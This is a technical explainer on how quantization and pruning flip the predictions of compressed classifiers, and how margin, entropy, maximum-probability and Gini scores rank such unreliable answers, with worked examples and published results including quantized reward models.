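# Margin, entropy and other uncertainty scores as detectors of unreliable predictions in compressed classifiers

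## Compressed classifiers and the two failures to detect

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a breed of dog or a customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request. Engineers often compress a trained classifier before putting it on a phone or a busy server, either by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). The smaller model is usually almost as accurate, but it gives different answers from the original on some inputs. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The original network labels one photograph a golden retriever, with probability 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel. An 8-bit integer (INT8) version labels it a cocker spaniel, with probability 0.16 against 0.12.

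The original model's output probabilities showed that its answer was a close call. Uncertainty scores use this kind of information. They are computed from a classifier's own output and are meant to flag inputs on which its answer is unreliable. A compressed model's answer can be unreliable in two ways. It may differ from the original model's answer, or it may be wrong. We can tell from the two dog labels that the answer changed, but not which label is correct.

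### From logits to an answer

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves order. The largest probability can be only 0.14 because ResNet-50 here chooses among 1,000 classes, and the 998 classes below the top two share the remaining 0.74.

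Each layer before that multiplies incoming numbers, called activations, by learned weights and adds up the results. Quantization rounds both the activations and the weights to a coarser grid of values. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for software that runs models on phones and other small devices, gives the rule as real value = (integer − zero-point) × scale. The scale is the size of one step on the grid, and the zero-point is the integer that represents zero. For weights, the zero-point is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127.

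Suppose a last layer has two classes, two activations both equal to 1, and a scale of 0.01 for the weights. Class A has weights 0.304 and 0.214, so its logit is 0.518. Class B has two weights of 0.256 and a logit of 0.512, so A wins. Rounding changes A's weights to 0.30 and 0.21 and both of B's to 0.26. B now wins, 0.52 to 0.51, though no weight moved by more than 0.004. In a real network, such errors arise in every layer and feed into the next, as happened with the retriever. When a build also rounds its softmax output, Google's specification sets the step at 1/256, which still leaves 0.14 and 0.12 five steps apart. The logits must therefore have changed before the final probabilities were rounded, because that rounding could not have produced the spaniel by itself.

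Magnitude pruning, a common form of pruning, is cruder and sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. With a cut-off at 0.22, class A above would lose its second weight and drop to 0.304. Networks still work after a surprising number of weights are removed, because many contribute little to the result. Other forms of pruning remove whole neurons, filters or layers.

A converter can read the range of the weights directly, but the range of the activations depends on the input, so for full integer quantization it has to run the model on some samples first. Google's *Post-training quantization* suggests about 100 to 500 samples. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models*, the guide to another widely used converter, calls them "calibration data". The name "range-setting data" avoids confusion with probability calibration, which is unrelated and defined below.

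### Flips and errors

The source model is the original, full-precision classifier. A flip is an input on which the source model and the compressed model choose different classes; some papers call this disagreement, churn or deviated behaviour. An error is an input that the compressed model misclassifies. Counting flips requires both models' predictions but no correct labels, while counting errors requires only the compressed model's predictions and the correct labels.

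In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured both on Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed set. They tested the source model and a 4-bit build on 31,275 public questions. Numbers marked "about" are derived from the source model's rounded accuracy of 83.7%.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
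|---|---|---|
| Source model right | about 25,740, no flip | 436 harmful flips |
| Source model wrong | 430 helpful flips | about 4,670, of which 134 are flips from one wrong class to another |

Flips and errors overlap only partly. The 4-bit build flipped 1,000 answers and got about 5,100 wrong, but only 570 inputs belong to both groups. A perfect flip detector would miss nearly nine in ten of the errors, because the source model had already made the same mistakes. A perfect error detector would miss the 430 flips that corrected the source model's mistakes. Missing those flips may be fine for a user who only wants correct answers, but it is a problem for an operator who needs the new model to behave like the old one.

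Not all 1,000 flips come from the rounding. The 4-bit build also ran in different serving software, and the unquantized model in that software already disagreed with the reference on 156 questions. Some of those differences may cancel against the effect of quantization, so subtracting 156 from 1,000 would not reliably give the number of flips caused by rounding.

Accuracy shows almost none of this movement. Its change is

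(helpful flips − harmful flips) / number of inputs = (430 − 436) / 31,275 ≈ −0.02 percentage points,

while the flip rate is 3.2%. The 134 flips between wrong classes do not enter the formula at all. One INT8 build of ResNet-50 in Rane's converter study likewise mended 102 errors and added 114, for a change of −0.15 points.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because wrong answers change much more often. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "flips" for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, point out that one would otherwise expect harm to dominate. A decent model has more right answers than wrong ones, and when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is correct. With 4-bit quantization, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 5.0% of its right answers on the multiple-choice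 benchmark MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. They attribute this difference to wrong answers being closer calls on average.

Wrong answers that change also become correct more often than expected by chance. In the Clef counts, 430 of the 564 flips that began from a wrong answer (76%) ended on the right one. This figure overstates the effect because some of the tasks are yes/no questions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Dutta and colleagues leave wrong-to-wrong changes out of their flip counts. Including them would raise the counts on multiple-choice tasks by roughly 20 to 40%, which matters when comparing their percentages with those from other studies.

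Harmful and helpful flips tend to cancel out in overall accuracy, but not always. Clef's 9-billion-parameter sibling, in a different 4-bit format, had 769 harmful flips and 472 helpful ones, and lost 0.95 points of accuracy. Still, the usual accuracy check can miss a large number of flips. Google's guide tells developers to verify that any loss of accuracy is within acceptable limits, and the 4-bit Clef build would pass easily. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that a large number of flips in the test set would probably cause a clear difference in accuracy, which developers would notice. The flip counts it reported were small, such as 62 in 10,000 test images for an 8-bit network. The 4-bit Clef build is a direct counterexample to the argument, because it had many flips but little change in accuracy.

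### Early work on single inputs

Researchers have studied which inputs compression damages since at least 2019. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning and recorded the label that each group of 30 predicted most often for every test image. They called an image a pruning identified exemplar if the pruned group's label differed from the unpruned group's. On ImageNet, removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.22 percentage points and produced 1,819 such images. Removing 90% lowered accuracy by about 4 points and produced 5,136, about a tenth of the test set.

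The exemplars were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified 39.81% of a sample of them correctly, against 76.75% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. The participants judged that 43.55% of the exemplars required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as retrievers and spaniels, against 8.9% of the other images. They found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the exemplars, against 8.9% of the other images.

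The exemplar counts compare majority votes between separately trained groups of networks, so they don't measure how many predictions flip when a single network is compressed. Part of the count may be ordinary variation between training runs, since conversion to 16-bit numbers, a very mild change, gave 2,019 exemplars, a higher count than for 30% pruning. Hooker and colleagues also compared labels because they distrusted the probabilities of uncalibrated networks, which uncertainty scores rely on. Later researchers compared a model with its own quantized copy and looked at confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) credits Proskurina and colleagues with the finding that 4-bit quantization does most of its damage on samples where the full model already had low confidence.

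### Measuring a detector

Suppose a compressed classifier gives five answers, each scored by its maximum probability (the probability of the predicted class). Answers with low scores count as suspect.

| Answer | Maximum probability | Compressed model | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | no |
| B | 0.90 | right | no |
| C | 0.80 | wrong | no |
| D | 0.60 | right | yes, helpful |
| E | 0.40 | wrong | yes, harmful |

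The source model was right on A, B and E, so accuracy stayed at 60% while two answers in five changed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If "bad" means wrong, the bad cases are C and E and the good ones are A, B and D, which makes six pairs. The score orders five of them correctly but ranks D as more suspect than C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If "bad" means flipped, the bad cases are D and E, the score orders all six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 1. A published AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target it refers to.

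A system can use a score by answering only the inputs whose maximum probability reaches a threshold and passing the rest to a person or a larger model. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those. With a threshold of 0.7, the system answers A, B and C, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1/3.

Lowering the threshold step by step traces the risk-coverage curve. Here the selective risks at coverages of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the area under the curve for a finite sample as the average of these risks, which is 0.20 here, and lower is better. The best possible ordering of these five answers, with both errors last, would score 0.13, and a random ordering would average 0.40.

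That area gives too much weight to confident errors, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Two other orderings of three right and two wrong answers, from most to least confident, illustrate the problem: wrong, right, right, right, wrong; and right, wrong, right, wrong, right. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their areas are 0.50 and 0.35, largely because the first list has a mistake at the top. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones, which gives both orderings an area of 0.24. On five of their six datasets, this change affected which scoring methods took the top three places.

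None of these areas sets a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability in the table were halved, AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject all five answers. Something similar happened with *MIRROR* (2026), a radiology model with 14 labels. One label had an AUROC of 0.830, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the model never predicted it in 12,000 test studies. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that two scores with equal AUROC can also differ at the threshold an operator cares about. Choosing a threshold requires information that the ranking doesn't contain, such as how many cases a reviewer can handle or what error rate is tolerable, and labelled data to check the result.

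Halving the probabilities would also change their probability calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Among answers given with probability 0.8, a calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If the table is split at 0.7, the top bin has average confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.67, a gap of 0.22, and the bottom bin has 0.50 for both. The ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.22, or 0.13. Like accuracy, ECE is an aggregate, so it can hold steady while individual answers change. Clef's ECE went from 0.025 to 0.023 in the same 4-bit build that flipped 1,000 decisions.

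## What margin, entropy, maximum probability and Gini measure

Maximum probability uses only the largest softmax output, while other scores use the top two or all of them. The input rated most doubtful can differ from one score to another. In the formulas below, classes are ordered from most to least likely, so p₁ is the probability of the predicted class and p₂ is that of the runner-up. K is the number of classes.

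| Score | Formula | Range | Suspect when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ | 0 to 1 − 1/K | high |
| Probability margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0 to 1 | low |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁/p₂) | 0 upwards, no limit | low |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0 to log K | high |
| Gini score | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0 to 1 − 1/K | high |
| DOCTOR | (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / Σ pᵢ² | 0 to K − 1 | high |

The logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats and can reach 6.9 with 1,000 classes. The logit margin equals log(p₁/p₂) because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the probabilities are enough to compute it. For the photograph that ResNet-50 labelled a golden retriever, the probability margin is 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02 and the logit margin is log(0.14/0.12) = 0.15. Papers also call maximum probability the softmax response or MSP, and the logit margin the confidence margin or RLog.

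Least confidence is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is wrong. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) similarly interprets the Gini score as the estimated chance of an error if the system drew its label at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely class. Drawing at random cannot lower the estimated chance of an error, so the Gini score is never below least confidence. The exponential of entropy is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. For instance, an entropy of 1.39 nats corresponds to four equally likely classes.

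DOCTOR, Granese and colleagues' own method, has two versions. The Gini version rejects an input when the ratio in the table exceeds a threshold, and the other does the same with (1 − p₁)/p₁. Both ratios have the form x/(1 − x), which rises with x, so the Gini version ranks inputs exactly as the Gini score does, and the other ranks them exactly as least confidence does, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write the Gini version as 1 − 1/Σpᵢ². This is the table's ratio with a minus sign, so a high value there means a confident answer.

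On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Granese and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.685 for the version with p₁ and 0.938 for maximum probability, although the two should have been equal. Cattelan and Silva suspect a numerical error, because the original calculation used only a limited number of thresholds and spaced them differently for the two scores.

### With two classes, every score gives the same ranking

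Let p be the larger of two probabilities, so that p lies between ½ and 1 and the other class has 1 − p. The scores become:

- least confidence = 1 − p
- probability margin = 2p − 1
- logit margin = log(p / (1 − p))
- Gini score = 2p(1 − p)
- entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With two classes, each score depends only on p, the probability of the predicted class. As p rises from ½ to 1, both margins rise and least confidence falls. The Gini score and entropy also fall, because their slopes, 2 − 4p and log((1 − p)/p), are negative above ½. All five scores therefore rank inputs in the same order, starting with those whose p is closest to ½, and have the same AUROC and risk-coverage curve, whether the target is a flip or an error. Only their thresholds differ. For example, p = 0.9 corresponds to a least confidence of 0.10, a probability margin of 0.80, a logit margin of 2.20, a Gini score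 of 0.18 and an entropy of 0.33.

Any difference between these scores on a two-class task must come from the computation, so such tasks provide a check on published comparisons. Granese and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. They reported an AUROC of 0.844 for both versions of DOCTOR and 0.837 for maximum probability. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, DOCTOR had to reject about 54% of the right ones and maximum probability 62%. Because the true differences here are zero, gaps of that size in their results with more classes are weak evidence that DOCTOR is the better score.

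With three or more classes, the scores can disagree, though sometimes only slightly. If the third and lower-ranked classes have very little probability compared with p₂, then p₂ is close to 1 − p₁ and the two-class argument nearly applies. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses this condition to show when the logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as maximum probability.

### Two inputs on which the scores disagree

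Suppose a classifier with eleven classes receives two inputs. It gives input A probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 for three classes and almost zero for the other eight. It gives input B a probability of 0.50 for the top class and 0.05 for each of the other ten.

Least confidence is 0.50 for both, a tie. The probability margin is 0.02 for A and 0.45 for B, and the logit margin is 0.04 for A and 2.30 for B. Entropy and the Gini score use the whole list:

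Entropy of A = 0.50 × 0.693 + 0.48 × 0.734 + 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.78

Entropy of B = 0.50 × 0.693 + 10 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 1.84

Gini score of A = 1 − (0.2500 + 0.2304 + 0.0004) = 0.52

Gini score of B = 1 − (0.2500 + 10 × 0.0025) = 0.73

So both margins flag A first, while entropy and the Gini score flag B first. The entropies are equivalent to about 2.2 equally likely classes for A and 6.3 for B.

Granese and colleagues show that, for a fixed p₁, the Gini score lies between 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₁². Here that range is 0.50 to 0.75, and A and B are near the two ends. Entropy can vary much more. If the other half of the probability were spread evenly over 999 classes, the entropy would be 4.1 nats. The prediction for the retriever photograph has a similar tail, with 998 classes sharing a probability of 0.74. With the top two classes unchanged, its entropy would be about 2.5 nats if ten of the 998 split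 that amount equally and 5.9 if all of them did. With many classes, entropy can therefore depend mostly on classes that have no realistic chance of becoming the answer.

### What each score assumes about the failure

If the probabilities are accurate, the answers to A and B are each wrong half the time, so someone looking for errors has no reason to check either one first, and least confidence correctly gives them the same score. Ranking by an accurate maximum probability is the optimal way to reject errors. Ranking one above the other makes sense only for some other kind of failure, or if the probabilities are inaccurate.

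The margins are useful for finding predictions that might flip. Any disturbance that narrows the gap between A's top two logits by a little over 0.04 changes the answer, whereas B's gap would have to narrow by 2.30. B has ten runners-up, any of which could overtake the top class, so its margin somewhat understates the risk from large disturbances.

If the probabilities are accurate, the probability margin p₁ − p₂ is also the amount by which a flip from the top class to the runner-up lowers the chance of a right answer. This is 2 percentage points for A and 45 for B. A flip on A is harmful with probability 0.50 and helpful with probability 0.48. The flips that are easiest to cause therefore do the least harm on average. An operator who needs the compressed model to match the source model should still check A first, but one who cares only about accuracy gains little from checking A.

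Entropy and the Gini score are better suited to finding inputs that fit no class well, such as a blurred photograph or an object outside the list. Entropy also measures how much information a reviewer would have to supply to settle the label, about 1.1 bits for A and 2.7 for B. But entropy can rank inputs wrongly by their chance of error, even when the probabilities are perfect. An input with 0.60 on the top class and 0.05 on each of eight others has an entropy of about 2.2 bits, so it would be reviewed before A if inputs were ranked by entropy, although its predicted class is more likely to be right.

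Decision theory gives a more formal account. A loss function states what a prediction costs once the truth is known, and each loss function has an "entropy" of its own, the expected cost of the best prediction available. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) sets out the three standard cases:

- Under zero-one loss, the system names one class and pays 1 if it is wrong. The best choice is the likeliest class, and the expected cost is 1 − p₁.
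- Under logarithmic loss, the system reports probabilities and pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. Its expected cost is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
- Under Brier loss, it pays the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Its expected cost is 1 − Σ pᵢ².

Choosing among least confidence, entropy and the Gini score therefore means choosing a loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) derives measures from the same three losses and notes that those based on entropy remain the most common in classification. Zero-one loss better describes a classifier whose users see a single label, so the popularity of entropy is a little odd in that setting. None of the three losses involves a second model, so we can't infer from them which score should find flips.

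### Rescaling the logits can change the ranking

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number λ leaves every prediction and every error unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest. It also multiplies every input's logit margin by λ, so the ranking of inputs by logit margin stays the same. But the probabilities become more extreme if λ is above 1 and flatter if it is below 1, by amounts that differ between inputs. The next table gives the scores of A and B at three scales, with A's value first.

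| Score (A / B) | Logits halved | Original | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.54 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.94 / 2.30 | 0.78 / 1.84 | 0.70 / 0.51 |
| Gini score | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.17 |
| Probability margin | 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.45 | 0.04 / 0.90 |
| Logit margin | 0.02 / 1.15 | 0.04 / 2.30 | 0.08 / 4.61 |

When we halve the logits, least confidence ranks B first. When we double them, least confidence, entropy and the Gini score all rank A first, as the margins do.

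The probability margin keeps A ahead of B throughout, but scaling the logits can change how it ranks other inputs. For example, one input might have probabilities 0.56 and 0.44, and another 0.20 on the top class and 0.10 on each of eight others. Their margins are 0.12 and 0.10, so the second input looks more doubtful. Doubling the logits changes the margins to 0.24 and 0.25, which makes the first input look more doubtful.

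Liang and colleagues call this sensitivity "disturbing" because a researcher could make a softmax-based score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, which does not change accuracy. Many published comparisons between scores use whatever logit scale training produced, so their results partly reflect that scale.

### Why the rankings converge as the scale grows

Liang and colleagues proved that maximum probability, DOCTOR and entropy all approach the ranking of the logit margin as λ grows. The reason is visible in the formula for the top probability:

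p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₂)) + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₃)) + …)

Each exponential stands for one rival class. As λ grows, they all shrink towards zero, but those of the third and lower classes shrink faster than that of the runner-up. Eventually only the runner-up's term matters. Write m for the logit margin z₁ − z₂ and e for exp(−λm). For large λ:

- least confidence ≈ e
- Gini score and DOCTOR ≈ 2e
- entropy ≈ (1 + λm)e

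All of these fall as m rises, so each ranks the input with the smallest logit margin first. The probability margin gives the same ranking, since it is about 1 − 2e. The published formula for entropy lacks the factor 1 + λm, but this does not change the ranking. Cattelan and Silva had derived the result for maximum probability in terms of temperature, a number T that divides the logits before softmax. A low temperature is equivalent to a large λ.

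The exponentials also explain why A and B tie at the original scale but not when the logits are doubled. At the original scale, B's ten rivals contribute 10 × 0.10 = 1 to the sum, and A's two contribute 0.96 + 0.04 = 1. Doubling the logits squares each term, so B's rivals contribute only 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, while A's contribute 0.92. Raising the scale therefore shrinks the combined contribution of many weak rivals much more than that of one strong rival.

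At very small scales, the probabilities are all close to 1/K. Maximum probability then ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and entropy and the Gini score rank them by the variance of all the logits. Real classifiers fall between these extremes.

### The four-Gaussian demonstration

To show the effect, Liang and colleagues drew points from four round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one for each class, centred at (±0.71, ±0.71) with a variance of 0.15 in each direction. The best possible classifier reports which quadrant a point falls in. It is linear, and each logit is the dot product of the point with the centre of a class. Liang and colleagues multiplied these logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, and drew the risk-coverage curves of maximum probability, DOCTOR and entropy at each scale. As the scale grew, the curves moved towards the curve of the logit margin,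 although the classifier made the same errors at every scale.

The true class probabilities in this problem are known and correspond to a scale of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so the classifier is underconfident at all four scales in the experiment. Four points calculated from the same set-up show how this affects the ranking.

| Point | Logit margin | Maximum probability at scale 1 | True chance of being right |
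|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| (1.5, 0.08) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

At scale 1, maximum probability ranks the two points near the origin as the most doubtful, because all four classes are close together there. But one of them, (0.2, 0.2), is the safest of the four points. The logit margin orders the points correctly except that it swaps the middle two. The margin counts only the nearest competing class, and (0.1, 0.1) has two that are equally near, while (1.5, 0.08) has only one nearby.

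Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rejected a fifth of the points. The logit margin rejected points along the boundaries, whereas maximum probability rejected points around the origin. Every point that the margin accepted lay some distance from the nearest boundary, while the other scores accepted some points with no distance to spare. This matters for compression, since even a tiny change in the logits can flip a point that lies on a boundary. (They also expected it to help on shifted data, which they tested separately.)

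However, the demonstration's choice of scales favours the margin as a detector of errors. At a scale of 6.7, maximum probability would equal the true chance that a prediction is right, so no score could achieve a lower selective risk at any coverage.

### Rescaling in two real networks

Cattelan and Silva measured the effect on trained ImageNet classifiers, two of which they examined in detail. They used a rescaled area under the risk-coverage curve, which is 0 for the best possible ordering and 1 for a random one. For the "tuned" columns, they chose the temperature that minimised this area on 5,000 labelled images, then tested it on 45,000 others. They tested the scores as detectors of errors, and neither network was compressed.

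| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, original | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned | VGG16, original | VGG16, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Probability margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Gini score | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy is about three times as bad as the logit margin before tuning. Tuning a single number removes nearly all of the difference and brings all five scores within 0.003 of one another, roughly as the limiting result predicts for a large scale. Cattelan and Silva chose this network because it had the worst confidence scores in an earlier survey, so it is an extreme case. They attribute the problem to underconfidence, particularly in networks that assign too much probability to very unlikely classes.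 One suspected cause is label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small target probability during training. The logit margin avoids the problem because it uses only the top two classes.

The order is reversed for VGG16, an older and less accurate network. Its maximum probability was already a good score and tuning did not improve it, while the logit margin was the worst of the five. The lower-ranked classes evidently carried useful information about errors, which the logit margin discards. Testing only one of these networks would have led to the wrong general rule.

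Liang and colleagues say that no scale between the two extremes is canonical. Engineers usually calibrate probabilities by choosing the scale that makes them fit the labels best, but in Cattelan and Silva's tests this scale was not the best for ranking. It lowered the figure for maximum probability on EfficientNet-V2-XL only to 0.351, while a temperature tuned for ranking lowered it to 0.196. On VGG16 it made entropy slightly worse, raising the figure from 0.197 to 0.206.

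## Why compression mostly changes answers with a small margin

Compression changes an answer only if it closes the gap between the predicted class and another class, and a smaller gap takes a smaller change to close. Whatever the compression method, the answer for a given input cannot change if every class probability moves by less than half the probability margin.

The proof takes two lines. Write δ for the probability margin p₁ − p₂ and r for the largest change in any class probability:

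- After compression, the predicted class has a probability of at least p₁ − r, and every other class has at most p₂ + r.
- The gap is therefore at least (p₁ − r) − (p₂ + r) = δ − 2r, which is positive whenever r < δ/2.

The retriever photograph had a margin of 0.02, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.01. The spaniel's probability rose by 0.04, from 0.12 to 0.16, which is four times that limit. With a margin of 0.10, the limit would have been 0.05, and a change of 0.04 could not have altered the label.

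*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) proves this result and notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the retriever could gain 0.05 of probability from the 998 unlikely classes, which exceeds the limit but makes the answer safer. The same proof works for logits, with half the logit margin as the limit. Such guarantees date back to at least 2016, when *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* derived a number of bits sufficient for a linear classifier to classify inputs outside the margin correctly.

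Liu and Zhu also turn the guarantee into a limit on the flip rate of a whole dataset. A flip requires either a small margin or a large change, so for any threshold t:

flip rate ≤ share of inputs with δ ≤ 2t + (average of r) / t

Suppose 3% of inputs have a margin of 0.02 or less, and the largest change in an input's scores averages 0.001. With t = 0.01, at most 3% + 10% = 13% of predictions can change. The 10% is a worst case, since an average of 0.001 allows at most a tenth of the inputs to have a score that changes by 0.01 or more.

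Such limits are safe but loose. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested a similar limit on language models, which act as classifiers when they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary. This limit replaces r with total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. A flip requires a total variation of at least δ/2, and this held at all 2.76 million changed tokens. But the typical compressed model's flip rate was only 16% of the limit. A useful prediction of flips therefore needs the typical size of the changes as well as the worst case.

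### Treating compression as noise

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) treats compression as adding random noise to the margin. An input with logit margin m in the source model has margin m + ε after compression. The paper assumes that ε is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and does not depend on m.

If m is positive, the answer flips when ε falls below −m. Dividing by σ turns this into the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −m/σ, written Φ(−m/σ). With two classes, m can also be negative, depending on which class we subtract from which. The bell curve is symmetric, so one formula covers both cases:

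chance of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ)

If σ = 0.5, an answer with a margin of 0.25 is 0.5σ from the boundary and flips with probability Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. An answer with a margin of 1 is 2σ away and flips with probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. Quadrupling the margin therefore makes a flip about 14 times less likely. An exact tie would flip half the time, and an answer with a margin of 2 would flip about three times in 100,000.

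Measuring σ doesn't require labeled data. An engineer runs both models on the same inputs, subtracts the original model's margins from the compressed model's, and takes the standard deviation of the differences. σ reflects the error in the gap between two logits, which can be much smaller than the error in either logit. For example, if compression raises both logits by 0.3, the margin stays the same.

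*When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) measured this cancellation in a different kind of system. Vector search finds the stored items closest to a query by comparing pairs of distances. Both distances in a pair involve the same rounded query, so their errors partly cancel. In one collection of text data, the variance of the error in a comparison was 2.4 to 7.4 times smaller than if the two errors were independent. In another, the factor was only 1.05 to 1.10.

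Lower error in the individual numbers doesn't guarantee fewer flips. When Xiao and Cao rotated the data before rounding, the rank correlation between the rounded and exact distances rose from 0.75 to 0.91, but the share of wrong comparisons also rose, from 5.8% to 8.8%.

The data also fit the noise formula at both small and large margins. Comparisons with a margin below a quarter of a noise unit flipped 48.6% of the time, within the 40 to 50% range the formula gives. None of the 309 comparisons with a margin above five noise units flipped.

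### The test on reward models

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers. Given two answers to the same prompt, a reward model acts as a two-way classifier that picks the higher-scoring answer. If we treat the scores as logits, their difference is the logit margin.

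The test covered eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from a family called GRM. Shewale and colleagues quantized the weights to 4 bits in up to four ways, for 30 combinations in all:

- NF4 and FP4 use unevenly spaced values.
- INT4-RTN rounds each weight to the nearest point on an even grid.
- GPTQ chooses the rounded weights with the help of sample inputs, so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

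RewardBench contains 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. On these pairs, the flip rate of the Skywork models ranged from 1.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model with GPTQ to 12.3% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model with INT4-RTN. Shewale and colleagues also tested five of these models on 3,780 pairs that each contain a correct solution to a mathematics problem and a persuasive wrong one. The next table gives the NF4 results on the combined set. The "window" is the range of margins below two noise units.

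| Reward model | σ | Comparisons in the window | Flips in the window | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.31 | 24.9% | 97.7% | 3.80% | 5.23% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.75 | 17.9% | 98.2% | 2.45% | 3.65% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 1.11 | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.01% | 2.65% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.00 | 11.4% | 100% | 1.46% | 2.35% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.92 | 7.0% | 100% | 0.71% | 1.33% |

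Across all 30 combinations, 88.9 to 100% of the flips fell inside the window. A high percentage means more when the window contains a small share of the comparisons. For the largest model with NF4, the window contained every flip but only 7% of the comparisons. For the smallest model with FP4, it contained 95.6% of the flips and 64.1% of the comparisons. The formula describes the location of the flips well, since it puts 97.9% of them below two noise units if margins are spread evenly.

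It predicts the number of flips less well. Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with INT4-RTN, the predicted rate was 15.7% and the observed rate was 12.5%. For the 3-billion-parameter model with NF4, the rates were 5.2% and 2.1%. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the gap.

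Most of the excess is in harmful flips. The formula predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times as many harmful flips as occurred, but its prediction for helpful flips was within 20% in 19 of the 30 combinations. Inside the window, answers that were wrong before compression flipped more often than right ones, at 30.7% against 16.1% for the smallest model with INT4-RTN. Even among small-margin answers, right ones were more stable than their margins alone would suggest, and the formula has no term for this difference.

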